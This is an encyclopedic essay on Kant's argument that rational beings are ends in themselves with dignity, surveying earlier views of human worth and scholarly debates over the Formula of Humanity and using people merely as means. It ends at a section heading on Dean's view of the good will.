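# Kant and the intrinsic value of human life

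## What it means to say that human life has value in itself

The belief that human life has value in itself, apart from anything it produces, appears in much of religion, law and everyday morality. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave its best-known philosophical defence. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that rational beings are ends in themselves. An ordinary end is a goal that someone tries to bring about. An end in itself already exists, and everyone must respect it in every action. He also held that such beings have dignity, a worth above all price (4:428, 4:434). Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Academy edition, the standard German text, so 4:428 means volume 4, page 428.

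Kant wrote about rational beings, but the popular phrase is that human life has value in itself. The phrase can mean at least three things, and people who argue over it often mean different ones.

To say that human life has value in itself can mean that being alive is good. The American philosopher William Frankena made a long list of things that are good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). He put life, consciousness and activity first, before health, pleasure and knowledge. In this sense, life is something a person has for a longer or shorter time, and it makes sense to ask how good it is, whether it remains good in a permanent coma, and whether it can become bad.

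Saying that human life has value in itself can also mean that the person living it matters. Someone in constant pain may have a life that goes very badly, but their pain gives others a reason to help because that person matters.

The phrase can also mean that human beings matter more than dogs, rivers or machines. Someone who thinks that dogs matter in their own right, and as much as humans do, will accept that each human being matters but reject this comparison. It is also possible to value one thing more than another without thinking that it matters for its own sake, as when a horse sells for more than a mule.

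A correspondence from the 1790s shows how much the worth of a person can differ from the goodness of her life. Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian reader of Kant, wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended, and later wrote again to say that nothing attracted her any more and that she felt superfluous. Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, uses the letters to ask in what sense such a person has value "in herself". Herbert asked whether her life was worth living, and complained that Kant's moral theory had no answer. The complaint has some force. If Kant is right, her worth as a person did not shrink when her life lost its point for her, and she and others must still respect it, but this does nothing to make her life more attractive to her.

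The claim that being alive is good is also ambiguous because it can mean that life is good for the person living it or that it is good, period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this distinction with health, which is good for a villain even if the rest of the world would be better off with the villain ill. A long life may likewise be good for the person who lives it, but this leaves open whether the world is better for containing it.

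### Where value comes from, and how people value things

Philosophers long divided everything worth having into what is good in itself, which has intrinsic value, and what is good as a means to something else, which has instrumental value. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that they were treating two different questions as one.

A thing has intrinsic value if it has that value in itself, and extrinsic value if the value comes from its relation to something else. Similarly, a ball's roundness is an intrinsic property, while its being loved by a child is an extrinsic one. This distinction concerns where a thing's value comes from, whereas the distinction between final and instrumental value concerns how people value it. A thing has final value if people value it for its own sake, as an end, and instrumental value if they value it as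 a means.

The two questions can have unexpected combinations of answers. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may treasure for its own sake, though they would not if it played no part in their cooking and their lives. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Nobody would put a physically identical pen from the same box in a museum. If these examples work, a thing can have final value because of something outside it, such as its history or its use. Kant's view of happiness is similar. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it good only if the happy person deserves it.

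Langton found a gap in Korsgaard's scheme. In Langton's example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake, but he does not value it as a means either. The ring may have effects, such as reminding him of his wife, but they are not why he cares about it. So valuing a thing for the sake of something else is a wider category than valuing it as a means. Langton adds that penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it, which makes instrumental value a feature of things as well as an attitude people take to them. Langton keeps Korsgaard's two distinctions with these corrections but rejects the theory of human worth that Korsgaard builds on them.

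Two consequences follow for human beings. First, nobody can infer what a person is worth from how others treat that person, because people can value things wrongly, as a miser does when he values money for its own sake and a schemer does when he values other people only as tools. Second, "human life has value in itself" may mean that the value depends on nothing outside the human being, or only that the value is not that of a means. For example, a believer may hold that every human being has worth because God loves each of them. This worth is strictly extrinsic, since its source is external, but the believer can still insist that nobody may treat a human being as a mere tool. The claim that the value is not that of a means is weaker and much easier to defend, and many who assert the stronger claim probably need only this one. Usage does not settle which claim is meant, because many philosophers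 still write "intrinsic value" for both.

### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed finding out what has intrinsic value by considering which things would be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". He later used the same kind of test against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only intrinsic good. A hedonist must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with knowledge, love, beauty and virtue but slightly less pleasure, which Moore thought absurd.

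The test can be applied to life by imagining a universe that contains a single living human body, which has never been conscious and never will be. There are no relatives to grieve and no doctors to learn from the case. Is this universe any better than an empty one? For someone who answers no, the bare fact of being alive is probably not what makes life seem precious. If the answer changes when the body wakes, thinks, and enjoys the sight of the stars, the reason is consciousness or what it makes possible. The test excludes usefulness and other people's feelings, which influence most real judgements about the value of a life.

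Moore himself gave one reason to interpret its results carefully. According to his principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought the awareness of a beautiful object was very valuable, for example, although the awareness and the object each have little or no value alone. Life, too, might be worth nothing alone and still be indispensable to wholes that are worth a great deal. Judging the sleeping body "no better than empty" therefore does not show that life adds nothing to a waking existence.

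The test also misses any final value that depends on relations. If Lincoln's pen is valuable because of its connection to Lincoln, it loses that value when we imagine it alone in a universe where he never existed. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross would have denied that the test misses anything here, because he held that value belongs to facts, such as the fact that the pen played a certain part in history, and never to objects. But then we have to accept Ross's theory of what can bear value before we can trust the test. Korsgaard (2025) raises a more basic difficulty in *The Natural History of the Good*, where she argues that whatever is good must be good for someone. If so, a beautiful planet that nobody will ever see is not good at all, and a reader who feels that it is has perhaps imagined someone seeing it. A solitary living creature is a different case, because things can go well or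 badly for it even when it is alone.

The main problem with applying Moore's idea to Kant is that Moore asks whether it is good that a thing exists, while Kant's claim about persons is about how people should treat those who do exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this reading with an argument. If a worth above all price were an infinite amount of Moore's kind of goodness, any world with rational beings in it would be infinitely good, and ours would be the best of all possible worlds, which Kant denied. The argument does not rule out every reading of dignity as a kind of value, since someone could hold that the worth of persons is a value that does not add up into totals. But it counts heavily against treating that worth as an entry on Frankena's list, to be weighed against pleasure and knowledge.

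### Human worth before Kant

The word "dignity" was in use long before 1785, mostly to mean rank. The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero applied it to human beings as such in *On Duties*, written in 44 BC (I.105–107). He says that animals feel only pleasure and rush towards it, whereas the human mind grows by learning and reflection. Anyone who remembers the excellence and dignity of human nature, he argues, will see that it is shameful to sink into luxury and fitting to live soberly. He then describes two roles that nature gives each person. One is common to everybody, because all people have reason and are superior to animals, and the other depends on individual character and talent.

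Dignity of this kind is comparative, because human beings have it by ranking above something else. It also places a demand on those who have it, and Cicero's point in these paragraphs is that human beings should live up to their rank. He does not infer that others may not kill or use them.

This way of thinking lasted a long time. *Kant's Idea of Human Dignity* (Bacin, 2015) cites a remark by John Locke, who imagined three answers to the question of why people must keep their word. A Christian will say that God requires it. A follower of Thomas Hobbes will say that the public requires it and the state will punish those who don't. One of the old philosophers would have said that breaking one's word is beneath the dignity of a man. The plainer social sense of "dignity" also survived. Johann Heinrich Zedler's German encyclopaedia, published between 1732 and 1754, defined it as "status, office,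 employment", as translated in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (von der Pfordten, 2009).

Hobbes had openly broken with the older view. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that a man's worth, like that of all other things, is his price, meaning whatever others would give for the use of his power. An able general is worth a great deal in wartime and much less in peace, while an honest and learned judge is worth more in peace than in war. The buyer sets the price, as in any market, however highly the seller rates himself. Hobbes held that even dignity is only the value the state puts on a man, which it shows by giving him offices and titles.

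If Hobbes is right, no human being has worth in itself. All human worth is extrinsic. It rises and falls with demand, and a person whom nobody needs has none. Hobbes still thought there were limits on how people may treat those whom nobody needs. In chapter 15 he lists, among the laws of nature, that everyone should acknowledge others as equals by nature, because people will not make peace on any other terms. This is an important objection to the common assumption that decent treatment must rest on inner worth. But it also makes decent treatment depend on what peace requires, and those who hold that human life has value in itself usually want a firmer basis for it.

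In 1672, the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf kept the idea of price but applied it only to things. Persons, he held, have esteem instead, which determines their standing relative to one another in communal life. Bacin shows how Pufendorf turned the old idea that humans are superior to animals into a claim that people can make on one another. In Pufendorf's view, the most effective reply to an insult is to say that one is not a dog but as much a man as the person who gives it. Since human nature belongs equally to all, everyone must esteem and treat others as natural equals. Kant took over the contrast with price and, if the philosopher Oliver Sensen is right, also kept the older idea of dignity as rank.

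August Friedrich Müller (1684–1761), who taught philosophy at Leipzig, came even closer to Kant's wording. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, quotes a passage in which Müller divides everything that exists into two classes. Persons exist for their own sake, while all other substances, living or lifeless, have no ends of their own and are destined only to serve persons as means. Müller uses no scale of ranks and does not appeal to market demand, and he puts animals in the same class as stones. But the passage offers no proof of the division, and the word "destined" suggests a purpose set at creation, which a reader who does not share Müller's theology has no reason to accept.

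### Four terms in Kant

Kant tried to reach a similar division from the idea of a moral law, and his argument uses a small technical vocabulary.

A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, such as "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I cannot." Two people who do the same thing for different reasons may be acting on different maxims.

The categorical imperative is Kant's supreme moral principle, which binds people whatever they want. A hypothetical imperative, such as "practise if you want to play well", no longer applies to anyone who gives up the goal.

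Kant states the categorical imperative in several formulas. The first, which is the source of the universal-law test, is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law (4:421). The borrower's maxim fails this test because if everyone in need made false promises, nobody would believe them, and the borrower could no longer get money that way (4:422).

A good will is a will that in fact puts duty before self-interest, and Kant calls it the only thing that is good without qualification (4:393). Humanity is Kant's word for the rational nature in every person, even a scoundrel, so it cannot be the same thing as a good will, which not everyone has.

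## Kant's argument of 1785 that rational beings are ends in themselves

Kant argues that rational beings are ends in themselves in about two pages of the second part of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:427–429). By this point he has explained what a categorical imperative would command, but he admits he has not yet shown that there is one (4:425). He now asks what such a law would need in order to bind every rational being. His answer depends on the idea of an end, by which he means whatever a will takes as its ground for acting. The argument has eight steps.

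1. Whoever acts, acts for some end. A law that binds all rational beings, whatever they happen to want, therefore needs an end that is valid for all of them.
2. The ends that people choose to bring about get their worth from someone's desires, so they can support only hypothetical imperatives.
3. A categorical imperative is therefore possible only if something exists that has absolute worth and is an end in itself.
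4. The objects of our desires do not qualify. Without the desires, and the needs behind them, the objects would be worthless, and the desires have no absolute worth to pass on.
5. Natural beings without reason do not qualify either. They have only relative worth, as means, which is why we call them things.
6. Rational beings, whom we call persons, remain. If they were not ends in themselves, nothing would have absolute worth, and there could be no supreme practical principle.
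7. Every human being necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself.
8. Every other rational being thinks of its own existence in the same way, and on the same rational ground. The principle that rational nature exists as an end in itself is therefore objective.

Up to the sixth step, this is an argument by elimination. (Korsgaard and Allen Wood find a different argument in the same lines, one that traces the value of our goals back to the person who sets them.) The last two steps start from how a rational being must see itself, and they are harder to follow than they look. An egoist can agree that all people regard themselves as ends and still refuse to treat anyone else as one, just as every football supporter may think his own team matters most without concluding that the rival team matters too.

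Kant's argument depends on the words "on the same rational ground". If I count as an end in my own eyes because I am a rational being, I cannot consistently deny that you are an end too. This would not follow if I counted as an end only because I am me, since your existence would then give me no similar reason to respect you. Kant therefore needs the first explanation to be right. In a footnote to this step, he puts forward the proposition about other rational beings as a postulate and says that readers will find the grounds for it in the last part of the book (4:429).

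### The conditional conclusion and Part III

Kant also makes the whole argument conditional, introducing its conclusion with the words "If, then, there is supposed to be a supreme practical principle" (4:428). A sceptic can accept every step up to this point and still argue that, because nothing has absolute worth, there is no categorical imperative. Hobbes, who thought that a man's worth is his price, could have argued this way. Kant knew that he had not refuted this sceptic. At the end of Part II he claims only that anyone who takes morality to be real must accept its principle, and says that he has not pretended to have a proof that morality is real (4:445).

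Part III is supposed to supply the proof. Kant defines a free will as one that can act without alien causes determining it. A cause that followed no law would be absurd, so a free will must follow a law that it gives itself. He takes this to mean that it acts only on maxims that could also be universal laws, which is what the categorical imperative demands. A free will and a will under moral laws are therefore the same (4:447).

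Kant argues that a rational being can act only under the idea of its own freedom, and that the laws binding a free being therefore bind it too (4:448). He does not try to prove theoretically that rational beings are free. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take a job. If she thought an outside impulse had produced her conclusion, she could no longer regard it as her own judgement. The same is true of any being that has reason and a will.

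Kant then worries that he has argued in a circle, assuming freedom to explain the moral law and the moral law to justify freedom (4:450). He escapes by distinguishing two standpoints. When we observe ourselves, we see that we are part of nature and that our desires have causes. But we also find in ourselves reason, whose activity goes beyond anything the senses supply, so we must count ourselves as members of a "world of understanding" too (4:452). We would always do what the moral law requires if we belonged only to the world of understanding, and always follow our desires if we belonged only to nature. Because we belong to both, we experience the law as something we ought to obey (4:454).

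This partly keeps the promise Kant made in the footnote. Each rational being must regard itself as the free author of its principles, for a reason that does not depend on which rational being it is. If I see myself as an end because I must see myself as free, I have the same reason to see you as an end.

Someone can still regard people as free and use them anyway. A con man knows that his victim weighs reasons and makes choices, and he manipulates him by supplying false reasons. Kant can reply that the con man is also free and so is subject to the moral law, which forbids the fraud. But then the prohibition comes from the law, whereas in the passage at 4:428 an end in itself was supposed to be the ground of the law. *Kant's Search for the Supreme Principle of Morality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Samuel Kerstein's 2002 book of that name, points out that Part III is mostly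 about the form of the law, its universality, and contains little explicit discussion of persons as ends.

Kant is also modest about freedom, which he calls an idea of reason "whose objective reality is doubtful in itself" (4:455). He describes the world of understanding as only a standpoint that reason has to take to think of itself as practical (4:458). The argument may well hold for everyone who has to decide what to do, but it does not show that persons would have absolute worth to an observer who never had to decide anything. According to the same review, Kant seems to have thought by the time of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that the kind of proof he had attempted in Part III was both impossible and unnecessary.

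### The lectures of 1784

Kant had tried out a shorter version of the argument on students in 1784, when he lectured on natural right at about the time he began writing the *Groundwork*. According to Hüning, Klingner and Sadun Bordoni, a set of notes under the name of Gottfried Feyerabend is the only surviving record of the course, which Kant gave twelve times between 1767 and 1788. *How Can Freedom Be a Law to Itself?* points out that the notes also contain the first securely datable use of the word "autonomy" in Kant's work.

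The opening of *Natural Right Course Lecture Notes by Feyerabend*, translated by Rauscher and Westphal (2016), is blunter than the published book. Kant says that all of nature is subject to the human will, except for other human beings and rational beings. The moon has value because it lights the earth and causes the tides. Animals have no value in themselves because they are not conscious of their existence. Kant recalls a poem by Alexander Pope in which a goose thinks that the human being serves her because he brings her food. The goose is right that he serves her, so one being's service to another is not enough to show which of them is an end.

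Kant argues that one thing in nature may be a means to another, and that thing a means to a third, but we must eventually think of something that is itself an end (27:1321). He compares this with the thought that a chain of causes must begin with a being that exists through itself. The comparison is awkward because three years earlier, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he had argued that such reasoning cannot give us knowledge of a first cause. Bacin (2020), in *End in Itself, Freedom, and Autonomy*, replies that Kant is not claiming knowledge here. On this reading, reason looks for something unconditioned wherever it finds conditions, so someone who thinks in terms of means and ends has to assume an end that is not a means, whether or not theory can confirm it. In the *Groundwork*, Kant dropped the comparison and kept only the remark that if all worth were conditional, reason could find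 no supreme practical principle.

Even if the chain must stop, it might stop at happiness, which people do not usually want as a means to anything else. Kant considers this in the lectures, though not in the corresponding passage of the *Groundwork*. He replies that the value of happiness is conditional on the value of human existence. If someone adds that human existence has value because it pleased God to create us, Kant asks why God's existence has value (27:1321). Bacin shows that the target was Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook Kant was teaching from and who derived right from God's command for the happiness of his creatures. The reply to Achenwall is good, since an act of choosing cannot explain the worth of the one who chooses. The reply about happiness is weaker, because Kant does not argue in the lectures that the value of happiness depends on the value of human existence. A utilitarian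 will say that the dependence runs the other way, and that human existence is good because human beings can be happy.

In the lectures, Kant also gives a ground for the standing of persons, which the *Groundwork* passage leaves for later. He says that freedom is the condition under which a human being can be an end (27:1320) and that reason is "merely a means" (27:1321). *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects the remark about reason with his later account of dignity. Bacin uses the lectures to explain the footnote of 1785. In the lectures Kant moved directly from the end in itself to freedom, while in the book he discussed autonomy in between.

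### Did Kant leave out a candidate?

Kant's argument by elimination works only if his list of candidates for absolute worth is complete, and Kerstein doubts that it is. He proposes another candidate, the state of affairs in which all rational beings are happy. This state of affairs is not an object of one person's desire, a thing, or a person, so nothing in Kant's list excludes it. The list also leaves out the good will, the one thing Kant calls good without qualification.

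Bader answers that these candidates are of the wrong kind. An end in itself has to exist before anyone acts, because only then can it limit what people may do. Universal happiness and a person's having a good will are states of affairs that someone would have to bring about. Only existing things can qualify, and each of them is either inanimate, animate without reason, or animate with reason. If the first two classes are ruled out, rational beings remain.

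Bader's reading also removes a puzzle in the text. Kant says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, by which he means settled desires. Most readers think he is rejecting a separate candidate here, although it is hard to see who would have proposed desires as ends in themselves. Kant later wrote that natural inclinations are good, and that it would be futile and harmful to want to root them out (6:58). In Bader's view, the 1785 remark only explains that objects of desire have conditional worth because their worth comes from desires, which have no absolute worth. The 1784 lectures support him, since the list there contains only inanimate things, animals and human beings.

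The wording of the *Groundwork* fits a little less well. Kant first denies that objects we can acquire through our actions are ends in themselves, and then denies the same of natural beings without reason, which include the moon as well as dogs. But this hardly weakens the argument, because every existing thing either has reason or lacks it.

Even if Kant's list of candidates is complete, he needs good grounds for eliminating every candidate except rational beings. In the *Groundwork* he simply asserts that natural beings without reason have only relative worth, and anyone who thinks that a dog's pain matters in itself will reject that claim. Bader also concedes that the elimination shows only that ends in themselves are found among rational beings. Some rational beings might still not be ends in themselves.

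Kerstein's candidate, universal happiness, can also be defended in another way. Even if it is not an end in itself in Bader's sense, it is unclear why a categorical imperative would need an end of that sort. In the second step, Kant argues that ends people set "at their discretion" have only relative worth. This does not cover an end that reason requires everyone to pursue, and Kant later held that there are two such ends, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. Consequentialists, who think that right action is a matter of producing good results, believe that morality rests on an end of this type. The elimination therefore succeeds against rival things but does not refute the view that morality begins with a goal.

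Kerstein defends Kant's principle differently. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he sets out eight conditions that a supreme moral principle must meet and argues that rivals such as utilitarianism fail them. For example, the principle must bind all rational agents, awareness of it as a law must be enough to motivate them, and it must yield a plausible set of duties. He thinks the case for the Formula of Humanity is promising but not yet conclusive. The reviewer objects to the condition about plausible duties because it uses our existing beliefs about duty as a premise, and Kant warned against deriving morality from examples (4:408). The objection is fair as a reading of Kant, but it is less damaging to Kerstein, since few people would accept a moral principle that allowed murder, however well it was derived.

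### The Formula of Humanity at work

Kant derives the Formula of Humanity from the claim that rational nature exists as an end in itself. The formula requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means (4:429). He then applies it to the four cases he had already used for the universal-law test: suicide, a lying promise, neglecting one's talents and refusing to help.

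In the case of the lying promise, Kant now looks at the lender. The borrower intends to keep the money, but the lender has agreed only to a loan. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the deception works only while he does not know about it, and so he cannot share the borrower's end. The borrower is using him merely as a means (4:429–430). Kant thinks this is even plainer in attacks on people's freedom and property.

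Kant adds in a footnote that this principle is not the Golden Rule, which tells people not to do to others what they do not want done to themselves. A criminal could appeal to that rule against the judge who punishes him, and many people would gladly go without others' help if this excused them from helping others (4:430). So treating people as ends does not always mean treating them as they would like.

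Refusing to help is wrong for a different reason, since someone who walks past a person in trouble is not using that person. Kant says that humanity could survive if nobody contributed to anyone else's happiness or took anything away from it, but that this would be only a negative agreement with humanity as an end in itself. If I take seriously that someone is an end in itself, that person's ends must "as far as possible also be my ends" (4:430). The qualification is needed because nobody can adopt everyone else's projects, but the formula does not specify how much help it requires.

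The two cases show that the formula has two halves, and English translations have blurred the difference between them. In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld pointed out that Kant's verb is "use", while two influential translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, wrote "treat". One can treat people badly without using them, for instance by showing contempt for them. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects that if the formula applied only to people we use, its positive half would be limited in the same way, and we would have no duty to help a stranger we are not using. Kant derives a general duty to help from this formula, so he cannot have meant the verb to restrict both halves. Kleingeld can keep her reading of the prohibition, but the positive half must apply more widely than the grammar of the sentence suggests.

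### When using becomes merely using

Using people is often harmless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get a meal. In his 1784 lectures, Kant gives the example of a mason who serves him as a means to build a house, while he serves the mason as a means to get money. Kant explains the difficult word, "merely", only by saying that the lender "cannot possibly" agree to what the borrower does, and philosophers disagree about whether the problem is that the lender could not consent or that he did not.

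Onora O'Neill and Korsgaard think the trouble with the false promise is that the lender could not consent to it. In O'Neill's view, people can consent to something only if they could also have prevented it by refusing. A repairman who lies to a customer about her refrigerator gives her no chance to refuse the lie, because she does not know about it. A mugger gives his victim no chance either, since he will take the money whatever the victim says. Korsgaard adds that a lender who saw through the false promise could only pretend to accept it as a promise. This account explains why deception and coercion are such clear examples of using people, and it stays close to Kant's words "cannot possibly".

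The view that we use people merely as means when they cannot consent to how we treat them runs into trouble with some cases. Kleingeld imagines a surgeon who kills a healthy man to save five patients with his organs. An extreme altruist could agree to this, so nothing in the nature of the act makes consent impossible, and on Korsgaard's account the surgeon does not use the man merely as a means even if he refuses. O'Neill can answer that a surgeon who will operate regardless leaves the man no way to prevent it. Her account has trouble, though, with an unconscious jogger whom a passer-by resuscitates, because the jogger has no chance to refuse and yet the passer-by does nothing wrong. One repair is to require that the agent made consent impossible. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise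 uses the sister-in-law merely as a means, which many people find hard to believe.

Kleingeld argues that an agent uses someone merely as a means if she uses that person for her ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on the person's genuine, actual consent to being used in that way. The textual evidence is good. Kant begins the example of the promise by saying that the lender does not share the borrower's end, and explains only afterwards that the lender cannot share it. In the lectures he says of a servant who makes a contract with his master, "He must also will it" (27:1319), so it would not be enough that a reasonable servant could accept the terms.

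The condition concerns how the agent reasons, which Kleingeld illustrates with a case. A dictator selects members of a persecuted group for deadly medical experiments, and one of them, a convinced utilitarian, happens to agree. The dictator would have used him anyway, so despite his consent she uses him merely as a means, like all the others. A passer-by who simply wants to save the jogger is helping her, not using her. If the rescuer cares only about becoming famous, he does use her merely as a means, but this does not make the rescue itself wrong. Kleingeld compares him with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children a fair price only because it is good for business.

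Some cases are still difficult for the actual-consent account. A doctor who gives an unconscious patient an experimental treatment as part of a study, because nothing else could save his life, uses him without his consent. So does a woman who stands where a stranger's body keeps the sun out of her eyes. Yet neither seems to wrong anyone. In *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), Fahmy concludes that consent matters only where there is a duty not to act without it, and nobody has a duty to ask permission before standing in someone's shadow. This gives the right answer, but it requires us to know what we owe to people before we can tell whether we are using them merely as means, and Kant wanted to derive what we owe them from the formula. Kleingeld has since replied to critics of the actual-consent account in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024).

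Derek Parfit doubted that the phrase "merely as a means" picks out a class of wrong acts. He thought that, in the ordinary sense, we treat someone merely as a means when we regard him as a tool and are willing to do to him whatever suits our aims. A gangster may have this attitude to the woman who sells him coffee, but if he pays and leaves, he has done nothing wrong. The example shows that the ordinary phrase describes an attitude, but not that Kant used it that way. A borrower who lies to his lender but would never harm the lender's family does not regard the lender as a mere tool in Parfit's sense, yet Kant still says that the borrower uses the lender merely as a means.

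Parfit also took the words "cannot possibly" to mean that the person could not rationally consent. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Parfit argued that the man could rationally agree to die for the five, so a principle of this kind would not condemn pushing him. He saw this as a reason to reject the principle. Kleingeld replies that Kant never allows killing, stealing or lying on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed. If actual consent is the test, pushing the man without asking him is forbidden.

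The prohibition is hardest to accept when many lives are at stake. If using one person without consent were the only way to save a million from a nuclear war, some philosophers would permit it. Kerstein therefore treats the prohibition as a strong moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. Kleingeld objects that this is no longer Kant's principle, which contains the word "never". She is right about Kant, but anyone who would use one person to save the million needs Kerstein's weaker principle.

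## Dignity, price and the feature of persons that Kant thought gave them dignity

A few pages after the Formula of Humanity, Kant contrasts price with dignity (4:434–436). He imagines a realm of ends, a community of rational beings living under laws that each of them both makes and obeys. Everything in it has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. This distinction gives a reason to doubt that saving enough lives can make up for the wrong to one person, an assumption made by anyone who would use one person to save a million.

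Kant holds that a thing has a price if something else can replace it, and he describes two kinds of price. Things have a market price when they serve needs and desires that people generally share. His examples are skill and hard work. An employer who loses a good carpenter, for instance, can hire another who is just as good. Things have an affective price when people enjoy them without needing them, and his examples are wit, a lively imagination and humour. Nobody sells a friend's wit, but it has a price in Kant's sense because another amusing guest could cheer up a dull evening instead.

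Kant's examples of dignity are keeping promises and benevolence that comes from principle, not instinct. He says nothing in nature or art could replace them. Their worth lies in the person's maxims, not in the results, so keeping a promise is worth no less when it turns out to benefit nobody. Kant had already said that a good will would shine like a jewel even if bad luck stopped it from achieving anything (4:394).

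A person can have both a price and a dignity. Bader points out that people are useful, so an employer can replace one carpenter with another, but a carpenter also matters apart from his usefulness. On this reading, Kant is contrasting things that have only a price with things that also have a dignity.

However, the examples of dignity are all ways of acting, not persons, and some people never act in those ways. So it is not obvious that someone who breaks his promises and helps nobody has any dignity.

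### Autonomy as the ground of dignity

Kant asks what justifies such high claims for virtue, and answers that virtue gives a rational being a share in making universal laws. He uses "autonomy" to mean the will's capacity to give itself the moral law, not a person's freedom to live as she likes. Someone who keeps a promise because it would be wrong to break it is following a principle that she lays down through her own reason for everyone, including herself, rather than obeying God or the state or trying to be liked.

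Kant argues that nothing has any worth except what the law assigns to it. The lawgiving that determines all worth must therefore itself have an "unconditioned, incomparable worth", and respect is the only fitting attitude to it. Kant concludes that autonomy is the ground of the dignity of human beings and of every rational nature (4:436).

The second step is doubtful. The metal bar that once defined the metre was the standard for measuring other lengths, but it was not infinitely long. Similarly, whatever determines the worth of other things might not itself have supreme worth. Kant's claim is more plausible if he means only that the lawgiving cannot have a price, because nothing outside it could set one. That would explain why dignity has no equivalent, but not why everyone must respect it.

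Kant also leaves it unclear whether dignity depends on using autonomy well. He says the dignity of humanity consists in the capacity to give universal laws, on condition that one is also subject to them (4:440). People who break the moral law have this capacity too. But in the same paragraph he ascribes dignity to the person who fulfils all his duties.

### The good will and humanity

The same uncertainty runs through the whole book. Kant singles out the good will at the start because intelligence, courage, wealth and even happiness can do harm when the will behind them is bad. Self-control looks like a virtue, but a villain's cool head makes him both more dangerous and more abominable (4:394). Yet Kant later ascribes absolute worth to every human being, good or bad. Bader states the puzzle as three claims, which cannot all be true if absolute worth is a kind of goodness:

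1. Only a good will is unconditionally good.
2. Humanity has absolute worth.
3. Humanity is not the same thing as a good will.

In *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Joshua Glasgow, Dean rejects the third claim. Most interpreters keep all three and deny that the worth of humanity is the kind of goodness that a good will has. In a review of Dean's 2006 book *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory*, Frierson explains how this could work. Everyone must always respect the capacity for choice, so it is unconditionally an end. But people can use it for evil, so unlike a wholly good will, it is not good in every respect. Korsgaard calls the good will the full realisation of this capacity.

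Interpreters who adopt this solution still have to say which capacity they mean, because a person can be good at choosing and planning without caring about morality.

### The capacity to set ends

Korsgaard and Wood think people have dignity because they have the capacity to set ends, that is, to decide what is worth pursuing. Wood argues that anyone who sets an end regards it as good, and is thereby committed to regarding herself as already an end. They most often quote Kant's remark that rational nature differs from the rest of nature because it "sets itself an end" (4:437). In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant also writes that the capacity to set any end at all characterises humanity. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he distinguishes "humanity", which includes the capacity to set ends and organise them into a plan for happiness, from "personality", the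 capacity to be accountable under moral laws (6:26–28). If the Formula of Humanity uses "humanity" in this narrow sense, the capacity to set ends is enough to give someone dignity.

But another passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals* counts heavily against this reading. Kant says that a human being, as a part of nature, has only an ordinary value, like the other animals. Even his understanding and his ability to set himself ends give him only "an outer value due to his usefulness" (Bader's translation), which is a price (6:434). One person can have more of this value than another, as when a firm pays a good organiser more than a poor one. Kant says that a human being is above any price only as a person, the subject of a morally practical reason. As a person, he has a dignity by which he can demand respect from every other rational being (6:435).

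Bader also denies that 4:437 is about setting ends in general. Kant writes "an end", in the singular, and Bader takes him to mean one particular end, which morality sets for us. The grammar does not settle this, since "a carpenter uses a saw" is not about one particular saw. The next few lines support Bader's reading better, because Kant describes an end that we need not bring about but may not act against. Either way, Kant is saying how rational nature differs from everything else, and he does not say that this difference gives it dignity.

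### The capacity for morality

Kant's most direct statement about what has dignity is at 4:435, where he attributes it only to morality and to "humanity, insofar as it is capable of morality". Bader and several other interpreters conclude that dignity belongs to every being that can act morally, whether or not it does. The passages about autonomy and morally practical reason support this reading.

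Bader distinguishes the capacity for morality from the mere capacity to set ends. A being might act on maxims that could be universal laws because they suited its plans, but only a being with the capacity for morality can act on them because they could be universal laws. Kant notes in the *Religion* that a being might be able to use reason to plan without reason alone being able to move it to act. Such a being could set ends, but on Bader's reading it would have only a price. Even if no such being exists and the two capacities always occur together, Bader thinks the moral capacity explains why people have dignity.

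The philosopher Paul Guyer thinks that, for Kant, freedom gives persons their dignity. Kumar (2021), in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*, observes that Guyer might mean the freedom to choose anything at all or the freedom needed to follow the moral law. If he means the second, his view is almost the same as the view that the capacity for morality gives persons their dignity.

Kumar raises a more serious difficulty. In the other half of the sentence at 4:435, Kant gives dignity to morality itself, which an account that mentions only the human capacity for morality leaves out. Kumar finds dignity in four places in Kant's writings: the moral law, the person, the giving of the law, and virtue. None of them reduces to the others, and human dignity depends on how they are related. This account fits more of what Kant wrote. But the four elements do not always occur together, so readers will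 want to know whether one is enough, especially in the case of a criminal who could have followed the law but did not.

### Dean's case for the good will

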